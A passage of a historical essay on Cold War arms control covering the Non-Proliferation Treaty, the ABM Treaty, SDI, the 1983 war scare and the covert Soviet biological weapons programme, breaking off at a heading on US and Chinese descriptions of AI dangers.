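Khrushchev may have been sincere in playing down the danger of a Chinese bomb, since his own arsenal would have been far stronger than a few Chinese weapons. But he was competing with Mao to lead the world's Communists, and plotting with Washington against a Communist country would have confirmed what the Chinese said about him. Even if he shared the Americans' fear, he had good reason to hide it, so they could not tell whether he really disagreed with them about the danger.

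American alarm then declined before China had tested a bomb. Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, argued in 1963 that a small Chinese arsenal would not greatly change the military balance in Asia, much as Khrushchev had been saying. If Johnson was right, a White House aide told the national security adviser, "there would be less incentive for us" to attack. Military planning continued, but The Diplomat's *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (2017) quotes Burr and Richelson's judgement that no civilian official had analysed the idea of an attack in detail until then. In September 1964 President Lyndon Johnson's advisers decided against an unprovoked strike. China tested its first bomb on 16 October.

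### A treaty against everyone else

After the Chinese test, American officials turned their attention from China to the countries that might copy it. President Johnson appointed a committee under Roswell Gilpatric, a former deputy secretary of defence. In January 1965 the committee recommended that the United States try much harder to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, including through a treaty.

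Soviet scientists had raised part of this problem eleven years earlier. Kurchatov's 1954 draft argued that Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace would spread the means to make bombs, because nuclear power stations also produce plutonium. The Soviet government used this argument when it formally rejected the plan. American officials could easily discount it because it came from a rival that wanted the plan to fail.

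By the mid-1960s the American and Soviet governments both wanted to stop more countries from getting the bomb, but they were concerned about different countries. Moscow worried most about West Germany, an American ally. Washington had proposed a nuclear force shared with its European allies, mainly to give the West Germans a part in nuclear defence, and Moscow would not accept a treaty that allowed such a force. The Americans gave up the shared force in 1966, and serious drafting could begin. Foster had said that Kennedy was already willing in 1963 to sacrifice it.

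The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty on 1 July 1968, along with Britain and many countries without nuclear weapons. Countries without the bomb promised not to acquire it and to accept inspections of their civilian nuclear plants. The five countries that had tested a bomb before 1967 could keep their weapons, but those that joined promised to negotiate towards disarmament and not to help other countries get the bomb. France and China did not join until 1992.

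This arrangement was far more demanding than the test ban and required inspections, which the superpowers had failed to agree on in 1963. They could accept them this time because the inspectors would work in other countries. Inspectors would learn nothing about Soviet missile bases or American weapons laboratories, so neither government had to choose between checking compliance and protecting its own secrets.

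The treaty did nothing about the bomb China already had. In March 1969 Soviet and Chinese troops fought on their border, and on 18 August a Soviet embassy official in Washington asked a State Department specialist over lunch how the United States would react if the Soviet Union attacked China's nuclear sites. Harriman had put a similar question to Khrushchev six years earlier. President Richard Nixon had begun to think of China as a possible counterweight to Moscow, and in September a senior American official said publicly that Washington would be deeply concerned if the quarrel turned into a major war.

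China's weapons had become more dangerous in the meantime, with its test of a hydrogen bomb in 1967, but the United States had almost lost interest in destroying them. Each superpower's fear changed more with its relations with Beijing than with China's arsenal. The Soviet question may also have been a bluff that Moscow expected Beijing to hear about. If so, it may have worked, because China agreed to border talks, which opened in October.

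## Missile defence, 1967–1987

While the United States and the Soviet Union were drafting the Non-Proliferation Treaty, they also argued about whether countries should defend themselves against missiles. In 1967 American leaders said such defences would drive both sides to build more missiles, and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, called this reasoning misanthropic. In 1972 the two governments signed a treaty banning almost all missile defences. When President Ronald Reagan proposed in 1983 to defend the whole United States, Soviet leaders objected with much the same argument that Kosygin had rejected.

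### Why a shield can lead to more missiles

An anti-ballistic missile, or ABM, is an interceptor that destroys an incoming warhead. Suppose Brovia, one of the two invented states from the first section, has 200 nuclear warheads. A surprise attack by its rival, Arden, would destroy three-quarters of them on the ground and leave 50 to fire back. Brovia's generals think the threat of 50 warheads landing on Arden is just enough to deter such an attack. Then Arden builds 50 interceptors, each able to stop one warhead.

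| | Warheads that land on Arden if Brovia attacks first | Warheads that land on Arden if Arden attacks first |
|---|---|---|
| 200 warheads, no interceptors | 200 | 50 |
| 200 warheads, 50 interceptors | 150 | 0 |
| 400 warheads, 50 interceptors | 350 | 50 |

The interceptors do little against an all-out Brovian attack, but if Arden strikes first, they stop every warhead Brovia has left. Arden's leaders may only want to save lives, but Brovia's generals have to consider that Arden could now attack without suffering retaliation, so they double their arsenal. Brovia can then land 50 warheads in retaliation again, and an all-out Brovian attack would land 350 warheads on Arden instead of the original 200.

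Brovia has to assume the interceptors will work, because it can't test them. If they stop only 25 warheads, 75 will land in retaliation, and Brovia will have built more than it needed.

In late 1966, US Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara argued to President Lyndon Johnson that a Soviet response would undo most of the benefit of American missile defences (*Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*). He estimated that a Soviet first strike in 1976 would kill about 100 million Americans. A package of defences costing at least $20 billion would reduce that to 10 million if the Soviets did nothing. But he was virtually certain that they would respond, and 650 mobile missiles would bring the deaths back up to 75 million. A lighter defence, at about half the price, would reduce deaths to 15 million before a Soviet response, but only to 90 million after it.

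McNamara concluded that neither defence would meaningfully reduce the damage. This is an odd conclusion, because his own table shows 25 million fewer deaths with the heavier defence. His case also depended on how much damage the Soviets thought they had to threaten. If 22 million American deaths were enough, they could offset each dollar of American defence by spending 25 cents, but if they wanted 66 million, they would have to spend about $1.67.

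The United States was already reacting to Soviet defences as McNamara expected the Soviets to react to American ones. The Soviet Union was building interceptors around Moscow and a second system, which the Americans called Tallinn, across its north-western approaches. American intelligence agencies disagreed about whether Tallinn was meant to stop missiles or bombers, and it turned out to be an anti-aircraft system. McNamara based his plans on the Soviets having missile defences around all their major cities by the early 1970s, and his response included missiles carrying several separately aimed warheads (MIRVs).

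### Kosygin's objection

When Kosygin visited London in February 1967, the British foreign secretary, George Brown, asked him to consider a mutual halt to ABMs. Kosygin thought Johnson and McNamara were asking why anyone should build defences when offensive weapons were cheaper, and he wondered what sort of philosophy concerned itself with "killing people in the cheapest possible way". He said that if all countries could perfect their defences, nuclear war would be neutralized. The State Department's *British Discussions with the Soviets on ABMs* (1967) preserves the notes that British diplomats later let an American official take from their record of the talks.

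He said he "fully understood" the American argument that one side's defences stimulate the other side to develop new offensive weapons, so he was not missing a fact that the British could supply. But he expected any money saved on defence to go into offensive weapons anyway, and he wanted a programme for giving up nuclear weapons altogether. He added that he did not want to develop ABM systems, which were very costly.

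Kosygin sounded just as firm in public, telling a press conference in London that defences which deter an attack could not be considered a cause of arms races. Six days later Pravda, the Communist Party's newspaper, published a much softer version, in which he said the Soviet government was ready to discuss averting a new race in both offensive and defensive weapons. Anderson (1967), in *Russians Agree to Missile Talks*, treated the Pravda report as the first hint that Moscow would negotiate. On 2 March Johnson announced that Kosygin had agreed to talks.

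Lyndon Johnson and Alexei Kosygin met at Glassboro, New Jersey, on 23 and 25 June 1967. Benjamin Read, a State Department official, later collected their exchanges on missile defence in *Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State (Read)*. Kosygin said the cause of tension was the development of offensive weapons "beyond reason". At lunch McNamara proposed limits on both offensive and defensive weapons. Kosygin replied that he would agree if the Americans would consider both kinds together, which McNamara had just suggested. That afternoon Kosygin was still complaining about an earlier speech in which McNamara had called offensive weapons cheaper than defensive ones.

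Two days later Kosygin again objected that the American proposals covered only defences, and Johnson again said they did not, according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation*. Kosygin then said he saw no real prospects for disarmament while the Vietnam War continued and the Middle East remained unsettled.

Kosygin may have misunderstood McNamara's case. Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador to Washington, suggested this that August, and thought McNamara should have made his case privately instead of in front of a crowded table. But Dobrynin also hinted that people in Moscow who opposed an agreement had been raising technical objections that diplomats could not answer, so Kosygin may not have had the authority to agree.

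He also had a reason to stall, because a freeze in 1967 would have left the Soviet Union well behind. The United States had about 1,000 Minuteman missiles, while McNamara expected in his memorandum that the Soviet Union would have only about 450 to 540 of its two newest types of missile by mid-1968.

### The 1972 treaty

Three months after Glassboro, McNamara announced that the United States would deploy a small missile defence after all. He justified it mainly by the threat from China. He had estimated in his memorandum that a limited system could keep American deaths below two million even if China had 75 missiles. Soviet leaders could understand this fear, since Kosygin had complained in London about China's nuclear programme, but interceptors that could stop Chinese missiles might also stop Soviet ones.

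Soviet leaders delayed arms talks by linking them to Vietnam and the Middle East, as the Office of the Historian describes. On 1 July 1968 Johnson announced an agreement to negotiate, but in August Soviet and allied troops invaded Czechoslovakia. The talks did not begin until 17 November 1969, according to NTI, a research organization that works on nuclear threats.

By then Richard Nixon was president and had replaced Johnson's system with Safeguard, planned for twelve sites, some of them to protect American missile bases. *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972* (Burr, 2001) uses declassified records to show how close Safeguard came to defeat. In August 1969 the Senate split evenly over paying for the first two sites, and Vice President Spiro Agnew broke the tie in favour of funding them.

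The Nixon White House did not adopt McNamara's theory. In May 1969 Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, told Nixon that a ban on ABMs was "probably not in our interest". A ban would make Soviet retaliation more destructive, and Kissinger suspected that this would weaken a president's resolve in a crisis. He and Nixon valued Safeguard partly as something to trade for limits on Soviet missiles.

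In April 1970 the American delegation offered a deal under which each side could defend only its capital. Burr suggests that Nixon and Kissinger expected the Soviets to refuse, which would have helped the administration get more money for Safeguard, but the Soviets accepted. The White House now had to ask Congress to fund interceptors at missile bases that its own proposal would prohibit, while Congress had little interest in paying for a site in Washington. In March 1971 the Americans proposed four sites for themselves and one for the Soviets, an idea Soviet negotiators thought absurd.

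By this stage, Safeguard had little military value. Two of Kissinger's staff estimated that, against the worst Soviet threat expected for 1979, four sites would save only about ten more Minuteman missiles than no defence. Kissinger admitted in private that he had "no military rationale" for the sites at missile bases. He also could not understand how he had come to accept the capital-only proposal.

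The two governments signed the ABM Treaty in Moscow on 26 May 1972. It allowed each side two sites, one for its capital and one for a missile field, and in 1974 they reduced this to one. Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)* gives the final limit as 100 launchers and missiles. The treaty also prohibited ABM systems based at sea, in the air, in space or on vehicles. Missile silos and large radars are easy to see from above, so the two sides could use their own satellites to check compliance and avoid the dispute over intrusive inspections that had defeated the comprehensive test ban.

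Kissinger defended the treaty to Congress with an argument much like McNamara's, that limits on defences reduced the incentive to keep deploying offensive systems. Yet the United States kept deploying MIRVs, which it had developed largely to overwhelm the Soviet defences that the treaty now kept small.

### What changed Soviet minds

Between 1967 and 1970 the Soviet government went from supporting anti-ballistic missile systems to wanting tight limits on them. Emanuel Adler, who emphasized the influence of expert networks, thought Soviet leaders had learned American ideas. *Unarmed Forces*, Matthew Evangelista's book about contacts between Soviet and American scientists, gives a similar account of the scientists' influence on both governments. Physics Today reviewed it favourably.

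There is some direct testimony that scientists helped change the Soviet government's view of missile defence. In 1964 American scientists told Soviet colleagues that a determined opponent could defeat anti-ballistic missiles and that deploying them would start a race between offence and defence. Lev Artsimovich, the head of the Soviet fusion programme, and Mikhail Millionshchikov, a vice president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, later helped to win over their government, according to von Hippel in *Arms Control Physics*. *Gorbachev's Unofficial Arms Control Advisers*, in Physics Today, describes a letter from the 1980s in which a group of Soviet scientists told American colleagues much the same story. However, all of these sources had reason to rate scientists' influence highly, since von Hippel took part in later contacts of the same kind and the Soviet scientists were hoping for American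 help against Reagan's missile defence plan.

Kosygin's remarks in London in February 1967 are harder to fit into this account, because he could already state the American argument accurately and he rejected it. If the scientists later changed Soviet policy, they must have made a familiar argument more convincing, perhaps to people other than Kosygin.

Raymond Garthoff, who served on the American delegation and later wrote histories of the period, is among those who give more weight to Soviet fear of American technology and to cost. Soviet negotiators expressed concern about Safeguard in the first round of talks. In August 1970 CIA analysts reported that Moscow had greatly reduced its own missile-defence plans, probably because it recognized that a determined attack could overwhelm the system. The capital-only deal would halt the American programme and let the Soviet Union keep what it had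 already built around Moscow. The National Security Archive concludes that Soviet leaders had decided a missile-defence race was not in their interest, a conclusion compatible with either account.

The two explanations are hard to separate, because a government that fears its rival's missile defence has already accepted half of McNamara's argument. The other half is that its own defence would also be dangerous. A government that believed this would choose not to build a missile defence even if it were cheap and worked well.

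Around 1980, the Party's Central Committee reviewed a proposal for orbiting interceptors to protect the Soviet Union from American missiles. Garwin (2025) reports that the Soviets rejected the system as too costly and vulnerable. These are objections to that particular system rather than to missile defence in general. If they were the main reasons, then eight years after signing the ABM Treaty Soviet leaders had still not fully adopted the American theory that missile defence is destabilising, even though the treaty prohibited space-based defences.

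The Soviet change of position looks more like what Joseph Nye calls simple learning than complex learning. Soviet leaders had discovered that missile defence was expensive and easy to beat, and that the Americans might be better at it. The growth of the Soviet missile force helps to explain the timing. McNamara had expected the Soviet Union to have between 800 and 1,100 long-range missiles by mid-1971, so a freeze would no longer leave it so far behind. The scientists may still have mattered, because they gave Soviet officials who wanted a deal a respectable argument for it.

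### The two sides change places

On 23 March 1983 Reagan asked American scientists to make nuclear weapons obsolete. Recent experiments with beam weapons had encouraged him, according to Physics Today's *The Strategic Offense Initiative*. He wondered whether it would be better to save lives than to avenge them, much as Kosygin had in London. The research programme that followed was the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which critics called "Star Wars".

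Reagan admitted in the speech that other countries might see defences as aggressive if a state combined them with offensive weapons. Four days later the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, called the plan an attempt to disarm the Soviet Union in the face of the American nuclear threat. He was describing the case in the second row of the table, where a shield that could not stop a full attack could still stop the few missiles the other side had left after a surprise attack.

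Andropov had an obvious propaganda motive. Podvig (2013) finds that Soviet officials never shared a uniform view of SDI in private, and that policy came out of bargaining between the military, the defence industry and political leaders. Evgeny Velikhov, a physicist who had taken part in the review of orbiting interceptors, already knew the main objections to such a system. He and other Soviet scientists argued that decoys and other cheap countermeasures would defeat SDI, so the Soviet Union did not need to build a copy.

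The Soviet Union nevertheless started several projects in the mid-1980s for new long-range missiles that could get past an SDI-like defence (Podvig, 2013). McNamara had expected this kind of response to an American shield, but SDI never produced a workable defence.

### The war scare of 1983

Soviet fear of a surprise attack began before SDI. In 1981 Soviet intelligence started an operation called RYaN, from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack", and asked officers in Western capitals to look for signs that an attack was coming, such as lights on late at night in government buildings. The United States was also preparing to put Pershing II missiles in West Germany, and Soviet leaders believed these could reach Moscow within minutes.

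On 26 September 1983 the Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, suspected an error and did not pass on the warning. In November NATO held Able Archer 83, an exercise in which headquarters staff practised the move from conventional to nuclear war. In the exercise's scenario, war started in Yemen and spread through Syria and Iran before Soviet forces moved into Europe (Miles 2021, *The Mythical War Scare of 1983*).

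Many writers have thought that Soviet leaders mistook the Able Archer 83 exercise for preparations for a real attack. Jones (2008), in *Operation RYAN, Able Archer 83, and Miscalculation*, calls the events of 1983 a dangerous and secret nuclear confrontation. The Conversation's *How the world reached the brink of nuclear war* credits an American general, Leonard Perroots, with preventing a possible accidental war by choosing not to respond to signs of a Soviet nuclear alert.

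The most authoritative support came from the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel that reviews American intelligence. Its secret 1990 report concluded that Soviet leaders had probably been genuinely afraid, and that the United States might have unknowingly put relations on a hair trigger. It criticized American analysts who had decided in 1984 that Soviet leaders did not see a real danger of imminent war. The government released most of the report in 2015.

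Simon Miles (2020) disputes this account in *The War Scare That Wasn't*. He finds that RYaN was nowhere near operational when Able Archer took place, and that Warsaw Pact observers followed the exercise calmly. If he is right about RYaN, it can't have supplied the false warnings that supposedly convinced Moscow an attack was coming. The Soviet services would also have spent more than two years on the system without finishing it, which doesn't suggest that they expected war at any moment.

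Neither side of this dispute has direct evidence of what the ailing Andropov and his closest colleagues thought that week. The Advisory Board had to infer their fear from American intelligence on Soviet military movements. Miles's observers may have been calm because they recognized a routine exercise, while a few people in the Kremlin, who knew less, were more worried. But if the leadership had been on the edge of pre-emptive war, its own military observers would probably have been alarmed too. Most likely, Soviet leaders seriously feared an American first strike in the early 1980s, but Able Archer did not bring them close to launching one of their own.

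The fear also affected Reagan's opinion of the Soviet Union. On 18 November 1983, a week after the Able Archer exercise, he wrote in his diary that the Soviets were so paranoid about being attacked that Washington ought to tell them nobody intended to attack them. He probably had not yet heard about any reaction to the exercise. He had previously tended to assume that Soviet leaders knew the United States was peaceful, which is the mistake Robert Jervis found in Dean Acheson's defence of NATO. The change did not make him doubt SDI, but he began to talk more about dialogue.

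### Reykjavik and the treaty of 1987

Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev, who had become Soviet leader in 1985, met at Reykjavik in October 1986. Gorbachev offered to halve the two sides' long-range nuclear forces and to remove all their intermediate-range missiles from Europe. In return, he wanted the United States to keep SDI research in the laboratory for ten years. The two men also discussed giving up all nuclear weapons. Reagan would not accept the limit on SDI, and they left without signing an agreement.

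Reagan and Gorbachev each thought his own position on missile defence was the safe one. Reagan saw SDI as insurance in case someone cheated or a madman obtained a missile, and he offered to share the technology. Gorbachev didn't believe him, and pointed out that the United States would not even share milking equipment. Better information about lasers would not have settled the disagreement, because Gorbachev doubted that the United States would share the technology more than he doubted that it would work.

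Yonas, in *It's Laboratory or Goodbye*, calls the talks a story of disinformation, missed opportunities and misunderstandings. He was the first chief scientist of the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) and has always felt that it played some role in ending the Cold War. Others have argued that it presented Moscow with a technological challenge it could not meet. But Podvig (2017), in *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?*, concludes from Soviet documents that SDI was not decisive in advancing arms control and clearly got in the way at Reykjavik.

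Gorbachev's scientists had been telling him that he could ignore the US Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI). In December 1986 he allowed Andrei Sakharov, the Soviet Union's most famous dissident, to return to Moscow after nearly seven years of internal exile. At a scientists' forum in February 1987, Sakharov argued publicly that SDI would never have military significance, so Gorbachev should stop making nuclear cuts conditional on limits to it. Two weeks later the Soviet leadership took the same view, according to *Sakharov, Gorbachev, and Nuclear Reductions* in Physics Today.

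Sakharov may have been less influential than the two-week interval suggests. Velikhov and his colleagues had been saying since 1983 that countermeasures would be cheap, and Gorbachev had still insisted on limits to SDI. The Democrats had also won control of the Senate in November 1986, after Reykjavik, which made it less likely that Congress would fund SDI in full or let Reagan reinterpret the ABM Treaty to allow tests in space. Gorbachev could therefore expect Congress to impose some of the limits that Reagan had refused.

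In December 1987 Gorbachev and Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. It eliminated both countries' ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, including the Pershing IIs. The Soviet Union destroyed more than twice as many missiles as the United States. The unequal terms made sense if Soviet leaders particularly feared a short-warning attack on Moscow, though Gorbachev also wanted better relations and lower military spending.

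The two governments still disagreed about whether missile defence made war less likely. Soviet leaders had decided only that SDI was not dangerous enough to justify blocking a treaty on missiles in Europe. They were slower to give way on long-range missiles, whose value a working shield would have threatened most directly. They tied cuts in those missiles to an agreement on missile defence until September 1989, and the two sides signed the treaty on long-range weapons in July 1991, almost five years after Reykjavik.

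## Biological weapons, 1969–1992

The United States and the Soviet Union signed a convention banning biological weapons on 10 April 1972, six weeks before they signed the ABM Treaty. Biological weapons spread bacteria, viruses or the poisons that living things produce. The United States had already renounced them, but the Soviet leadership had just approved an enormous expansion of its own programme. It secretly continued the programme for about seventeen years after the convention took effect in March 1975.

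### Why Nixon gave them up

The United States had worked on biological weapons since the Second World War, and in the 1960s it tested live germs over the Pacific. Even if the weapons worked, it was unclear when anyone would use them, because an infected soldier can fight for days before he falls ill and a change of wind can carry the germs elsewhere. The United States also had thousands of nuclear warheads, so it had little need for a slower and less predictable way to kill large numbers of people.

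The Nixon administration reviewed its policy on biological weapons in 1969. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who knew Henry Kissinger, was one of the scientists who advised it. Meselson argued that germ weapons added little to American strength, but that a poor country might one day make them cheaply and would learn how from American research. He concluded that the United States would be safer if it gave the weapons up and helped to discredit them. A panel of the president's science advisers also recommended stopping, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep the option open.

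On 25 November 1969 Nixon renounced biological weapons and limited American work to defences such as vaccines. The Office of the Historian's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969) shows that he also told his government to treat chemical and biological warfare as separate subjects. This allowed him to give up biological weapons while keeping poison gas for retaliation.

Nixon publicly described a shared hazard, saying that biological weapons had "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences", but he privately told his speechwriter William Safire that the United States would answer any germ attack with nuclear weapons. He also had a political motive, because critics were attacking his government for using tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam. The weapon's poor military value and the third-party threat probably mattered more to the decision than the fear of a global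 epidemic. Neither consideration depended on what Moscow thought, and Nixon asked the Soviet Union for nothing in return.

### A ban without inspectors

Britain proposed a separate treaty on biological weapons in July 1969. The Soviet Union opposed the idea until 1971, then negotiated the final text with the United States. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire germs or toxins of types or in quantities that have no peaceful justification. They also give up equipment for delivering germs or toxins as weapons. Whether a stock is legal depends largely on the owner's purpose, because a laboratory needs live anthrax to test a vaccine.

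The convention did not provide for inspections. A member that suspected another of a violation could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Leitenberg writes in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014) that the superpowers removed on-site verification and a ban on research from the British draft, although the historians Jonathan Tucker and Erin Mahan say the draft never included on-site verification. The United States could accept a treaty it had no way to verify because it had already given up biological weapons and was relying on its nuclear arsenal to deter a biological attack.

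Arkady Shevchenko, a senior Soviet diplomat who defected in 1978, wrote in his memoirs that Andrei Gromyko, by then foreign minister, wanted the treaty for propaganda. He also wrote that the military told Gromyko to sign because, without international controls, nobody would know what the military was doing. Defectors have reasons to make their former employers look bad, but Shevchenko's account fits what the Soviet Union did next.

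### What the Soviet Union built

The Soviet programme dated from 1928, and by the late 1960s some defence ministry officials doubted that it was worth keeping. They thought nuclear weapons had made it unnecessary, according to Zilinskas's *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (2016). Igor Domaradskij, a scientist who later worked in the programme, claimed that the military command had considered closing it. The same doubt existed in Washington at about the same time, but the doubters in Moscow lost, partly because a leading Soviet scientist gave the opposite advice to Meselson's.

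Yuri Ovchinnikov, a Soviet biochemist with good contacts in the Communist Party, probably learned from Western colleagues that they would soon be able to move genes from one organism to another. Soviet biology was far behind, because Stalin and Khrushchev had backed the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, who rejected genetics. In 1970 or early 1971 Ovchinnikov reportedly told the Party's Central Committee that the new genetic methods were vital to national defence.

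Several former weapons scientists told Zilinskas and Milton Leitenberg, who wrote a 2012 history of the programme, that Ovchinnikov wanted influence and money for research and had no personal interest in weapons. He reportedly said that the Central Committee would not pay for ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support". Emanuel Adler credited scientific contacts with helping nuclear arms control, but Ovchinnikov's contacts gave him an argument for a new weapon.

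His most important military ally was General Yefim Smirnov, who had run the programme since the 1950s. A secret edict of 1971 gave military biotechnology high priority and ordered the creation of Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organization that answered to the General Staff. The cover story for outsiders was that Biopreparat's institutes did civilian research, while the cover story for many of the institutes' own staff was that they were working on defences against germ weapons. At Vector, its virus institute in Siberia, only 30 of 4,200 employees had the clearance to know that the work was offensive, according to CISSM (2013), a research centre at the University of Maryland. Domaradskij thought any adult would have guessed that it was.

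A Strategic Studies Quarterly review of the 2012 history *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* puts the programme's staff at 65,000. Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 research and production sites, including at least seven or eight plants that together could have begun making thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of an order. Soviet scientists created antibiotic-resistant strains of anthrax and plague. But the weapons in storage in 1990 still contained ordinary strains, and Soviet bombers could not have delivered them to any part of the American mainland except Alaska. Leitenberg infers that the targets would have been in Europe and China.

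In April 1979 a military plant in Sverdlovsk accidentally released anthrax spores, which the wind carried over part of the city and on to six villages. At least 68 people died, according to "Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare" (*Bangor Daily News*, 2012). The Soviet government blamed tainted meat. When American diplomats repeatedly asked for an explanation, Soviet officials accused them of harming the Biological Weapons Convention and destroying détente. A 1994 study by Meselson and his colleagues showed that most of the victims had been in a narrow zone downwind of the plant.

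Soviet officials treated the fatal accident at Sverdlovsk as a problem of location rather than a sign of a shared hazard, and moved production to Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan. They had responded similarly in 1937, moving an institute to an island after one of its scientists unknowingly carried plague from his laboratory to Moscow, where he and two other people died. Another island, in the Aral Sea, remained a test site after smallpox escaped from an open-air test there in the early 1970s and killed several people in a nearby port.

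### Defectors and denials

In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain and revealed how large the Soviet biological weapons programme was. The following spring the British and American governments asked Moscow to shut it down. The National Security Archive's *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (2010) describes internal documents in which Soviet leaders debated the cover-up. The people responsible for the programme wrote the official denial, and Kanatjan Alibekov, Biopreparat's deputy director, took it to the foreign ministry. Viktor Karpov, a deputy minister, replied that he knew "none of what is written here is true".

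Gorbachev also knew about the programme but denied it to President George Bush and the British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher. Leitenberg counts as many as fifteen occasions between May 1990 and July 1991 when Western leaders and officials pressed Gorbachev or his foreign minister about it. By then Gorbachev was losing control of the country and had turned to the army and the KGB, the Soviet security service, for support.

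The Politburo, the Party's top decision-making body, began discussing the programme in November 1986, almost three years before Pasechnik defected. CISSM attributes these discussions to negotiations on a chemical weapons treaty that might have brought foreign inspectors to Soviet plants. The Politburo planned to destroy the stockpiles and keep the rest of the programme, but those in charge of the stockpiles delayed destroying them.

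After the Soviet Union collapsed, Russian president Boris Yeltsin admitted under American pressure that the programme had existed, and in April 1992 he banned it by decree. In September, Russia, the United States and Britain signed a trilateral statement in Moscow, in which Russia acknowledged the violation and promised access to its military biological sites. Western teams visited some civilian sites, but Russian negotiators demanded agreement on definitions and procedures before any military visits, and the talks ended in 1996. The men who had run the programme kept their jobs, and the three main military laboratories stayed closed to outsiders.

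### Did Moscow think the Americans were cheating?

All the former Soviet weapons scientists whom Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed had attended briefings at which KGB officers said that the United States had a secret biological weapons programme and that the Soviet Union had to have one too. The officers never presented any evidence. Some of the scientists thought the briefings were a crude appeal to patriotism, but Zilinskas thinks military scientists and planners may have believed them.

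The Soviets had some grounds for suspicion. The United States had run a biological weapons programme until 1969. In 1970 the lead article in a US Army journal discussed "ethnic weapons" that would harm only people of certain races. Zilinskas suggests that Soviet officers would have taken the article for official policy, because nobody in the Soviet Union could have published such a thing without approval. The United States also continued its defensive research, which can look much like the early stages of weapons work. When the Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, toured former American weapons laboratories in August 1972, he complained that the visit was superficial.

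American intelligence had also encouraged Soviet suspicion. From about 1965 the FBI and the US Army used double agents, including a Soviet military intelligence officer named Dmitri Polyakov, to mislead Moscow about American chemical and biological research. After Nixon's announcement, they sent messages claiming that the United States still had a secret offensive programme. The National Security Council and the CIA found out in 1971, and the operation ended by the middle of that year. In *Polyakov's Run*, Garthoff (2000) questioned whether the deception had been wise.

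The deception could have done a lot of damage. If Soviet leaders trusted private statements more than public ones, as the White House did during the Berlin Crisis, they might have believed secret reports from their own agents over a presidential speech. The timing is also consistent with the deception having had an effect, since the Soviet leadership decided to expand its programme at some point between 1969 and the end of 1971.

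Leitenberg nevertheless concludes that the deception did not affect the Soviet decision to violate the convention. He interviewed former Politburo staff, diplomats and programme managers, and notes that the operation never appears in the Central Committee documents. But those documents date from 1986 to 1992, so its absence is weak evidence about a decision made around 1971. According to the Bangor Daily News, he and Zilinskas wrote in their 2012 book that false American stories may have led to a massive expansion of Soviet work on anthrax. Both conclusions could be right if the deception influenced which weapons the Soviet Union made but not its decision to violate the convention.

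Senior intelligence officials are the least likely to have been fooled. Zilinskas argues that they saw the raw reports and would have known that the American programme had ended, but did not necessarily tell anyone else. Between 1971 and 1992 Soviet intelligence never found a site where a secret American programme could have been running. But in May 1990 Lev Zaikov, the Central Committee secretary in charge of the defence industry, told Gorbachev in a secret memorandum that the United States had a secret programme too. He may have believed it, or wanted an excuse for the Soviet one. Alibekov, later known as Ken Alibek, had worked on Soviet biological weapons for more than fifteen years when he toured American sites in December 1991. He defected in 1992 and later wrote that the tour had convinced him there was no American programme.

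The documents that might settle the question are still secret. Pasechnik heard about Ovchinnikov's memorandum to the Central Committee from friends but never read it. According to CISSM, the 2012 book draws on interviews, Central Committee papers and declassified Western files. But the scientists who agreed to talk came mostly from Biopreparat and lacked the clearance to know what the leaders had discussed. Historians also have no reliable record of how the military meant to use the weapons, or against whom.

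It may not have mattered much whether Soviet leaders believed in a secret American programme. If the Americans were cheating, Soviet generals would want to match them. If the Americans had stopped, a secret programme would give the Soviet Union weapons that nobody else was preparing to defend against, and Zilinskas thinks this was part of the appeal. The generals therefore had the preferences of a player in a prisoner's dilemma, while Nixon preferred to do without the weapon whatever the Soviet Union did. Proof that the Americans had stopped would have made it harder for the KGB to brief otherwise, but it would probably not have changed the Soviet decision.

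### Two treaties in the spring of 1972

The Soviet signature on the Biological Weapons Convention shows only that Moscow saw some advantage in signing, which could have been propaganda, better relations with Washington or the disarmament of other countries. The American signature is not much better evidence of fear, because the United States had already renounced biological weapons. The United States also destroyed its stocks and began converting its main weapons laboratories to cancer research, and these actions outside the treaty are better evidence of how it judged the weapon.

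Soviet leaders also violated the ABM Treaty by building a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, where the treaty did not allow one. American satellites spotted it in 1983, before it was finished, and in 1989 the Soviet government admitted the violation and agreed to dismantle the radar. The biological programme was a far larger violation, but Western governments did not learn its full extent until a scientist defected. Satellite photographs cannot show whether a fermenter inside a building is growing anthrax for a bomb or for a vaccine. Verification could therefore make up for the lack of a shared view on missile defence, but not on biological weapons.

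The Politburo's plans in 1986 suggest that inspections would have had some effect. Soviet leaders prepared to destroy their stockpiles because they expected inspections, although they still wanted the research to continue. But inspections of biological laboratories expose secrets on both sides. The trilateral process gave Russia reciprocal rights, and its negotiators demanded access to American military medical laboratories overseas. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft protocol that would have added inspections to the convention, partly because it feared exposing its own defence and commercial secrets.

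## How the United States and China describe the dangers of AI, 2017–2026

The United States and China have published far more about AI than the Soviet Union did about germ weapons, so outsiders can follow how each government describes the dangers. Both governments worried about falling behind before they said much about AI harming the country that has it. Official concern about this shared danger then grew in China while it faded in the United States, and the two governments did not both stress it at the same time until 2026.

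### From China's 2017 plan to America's 2025 plan

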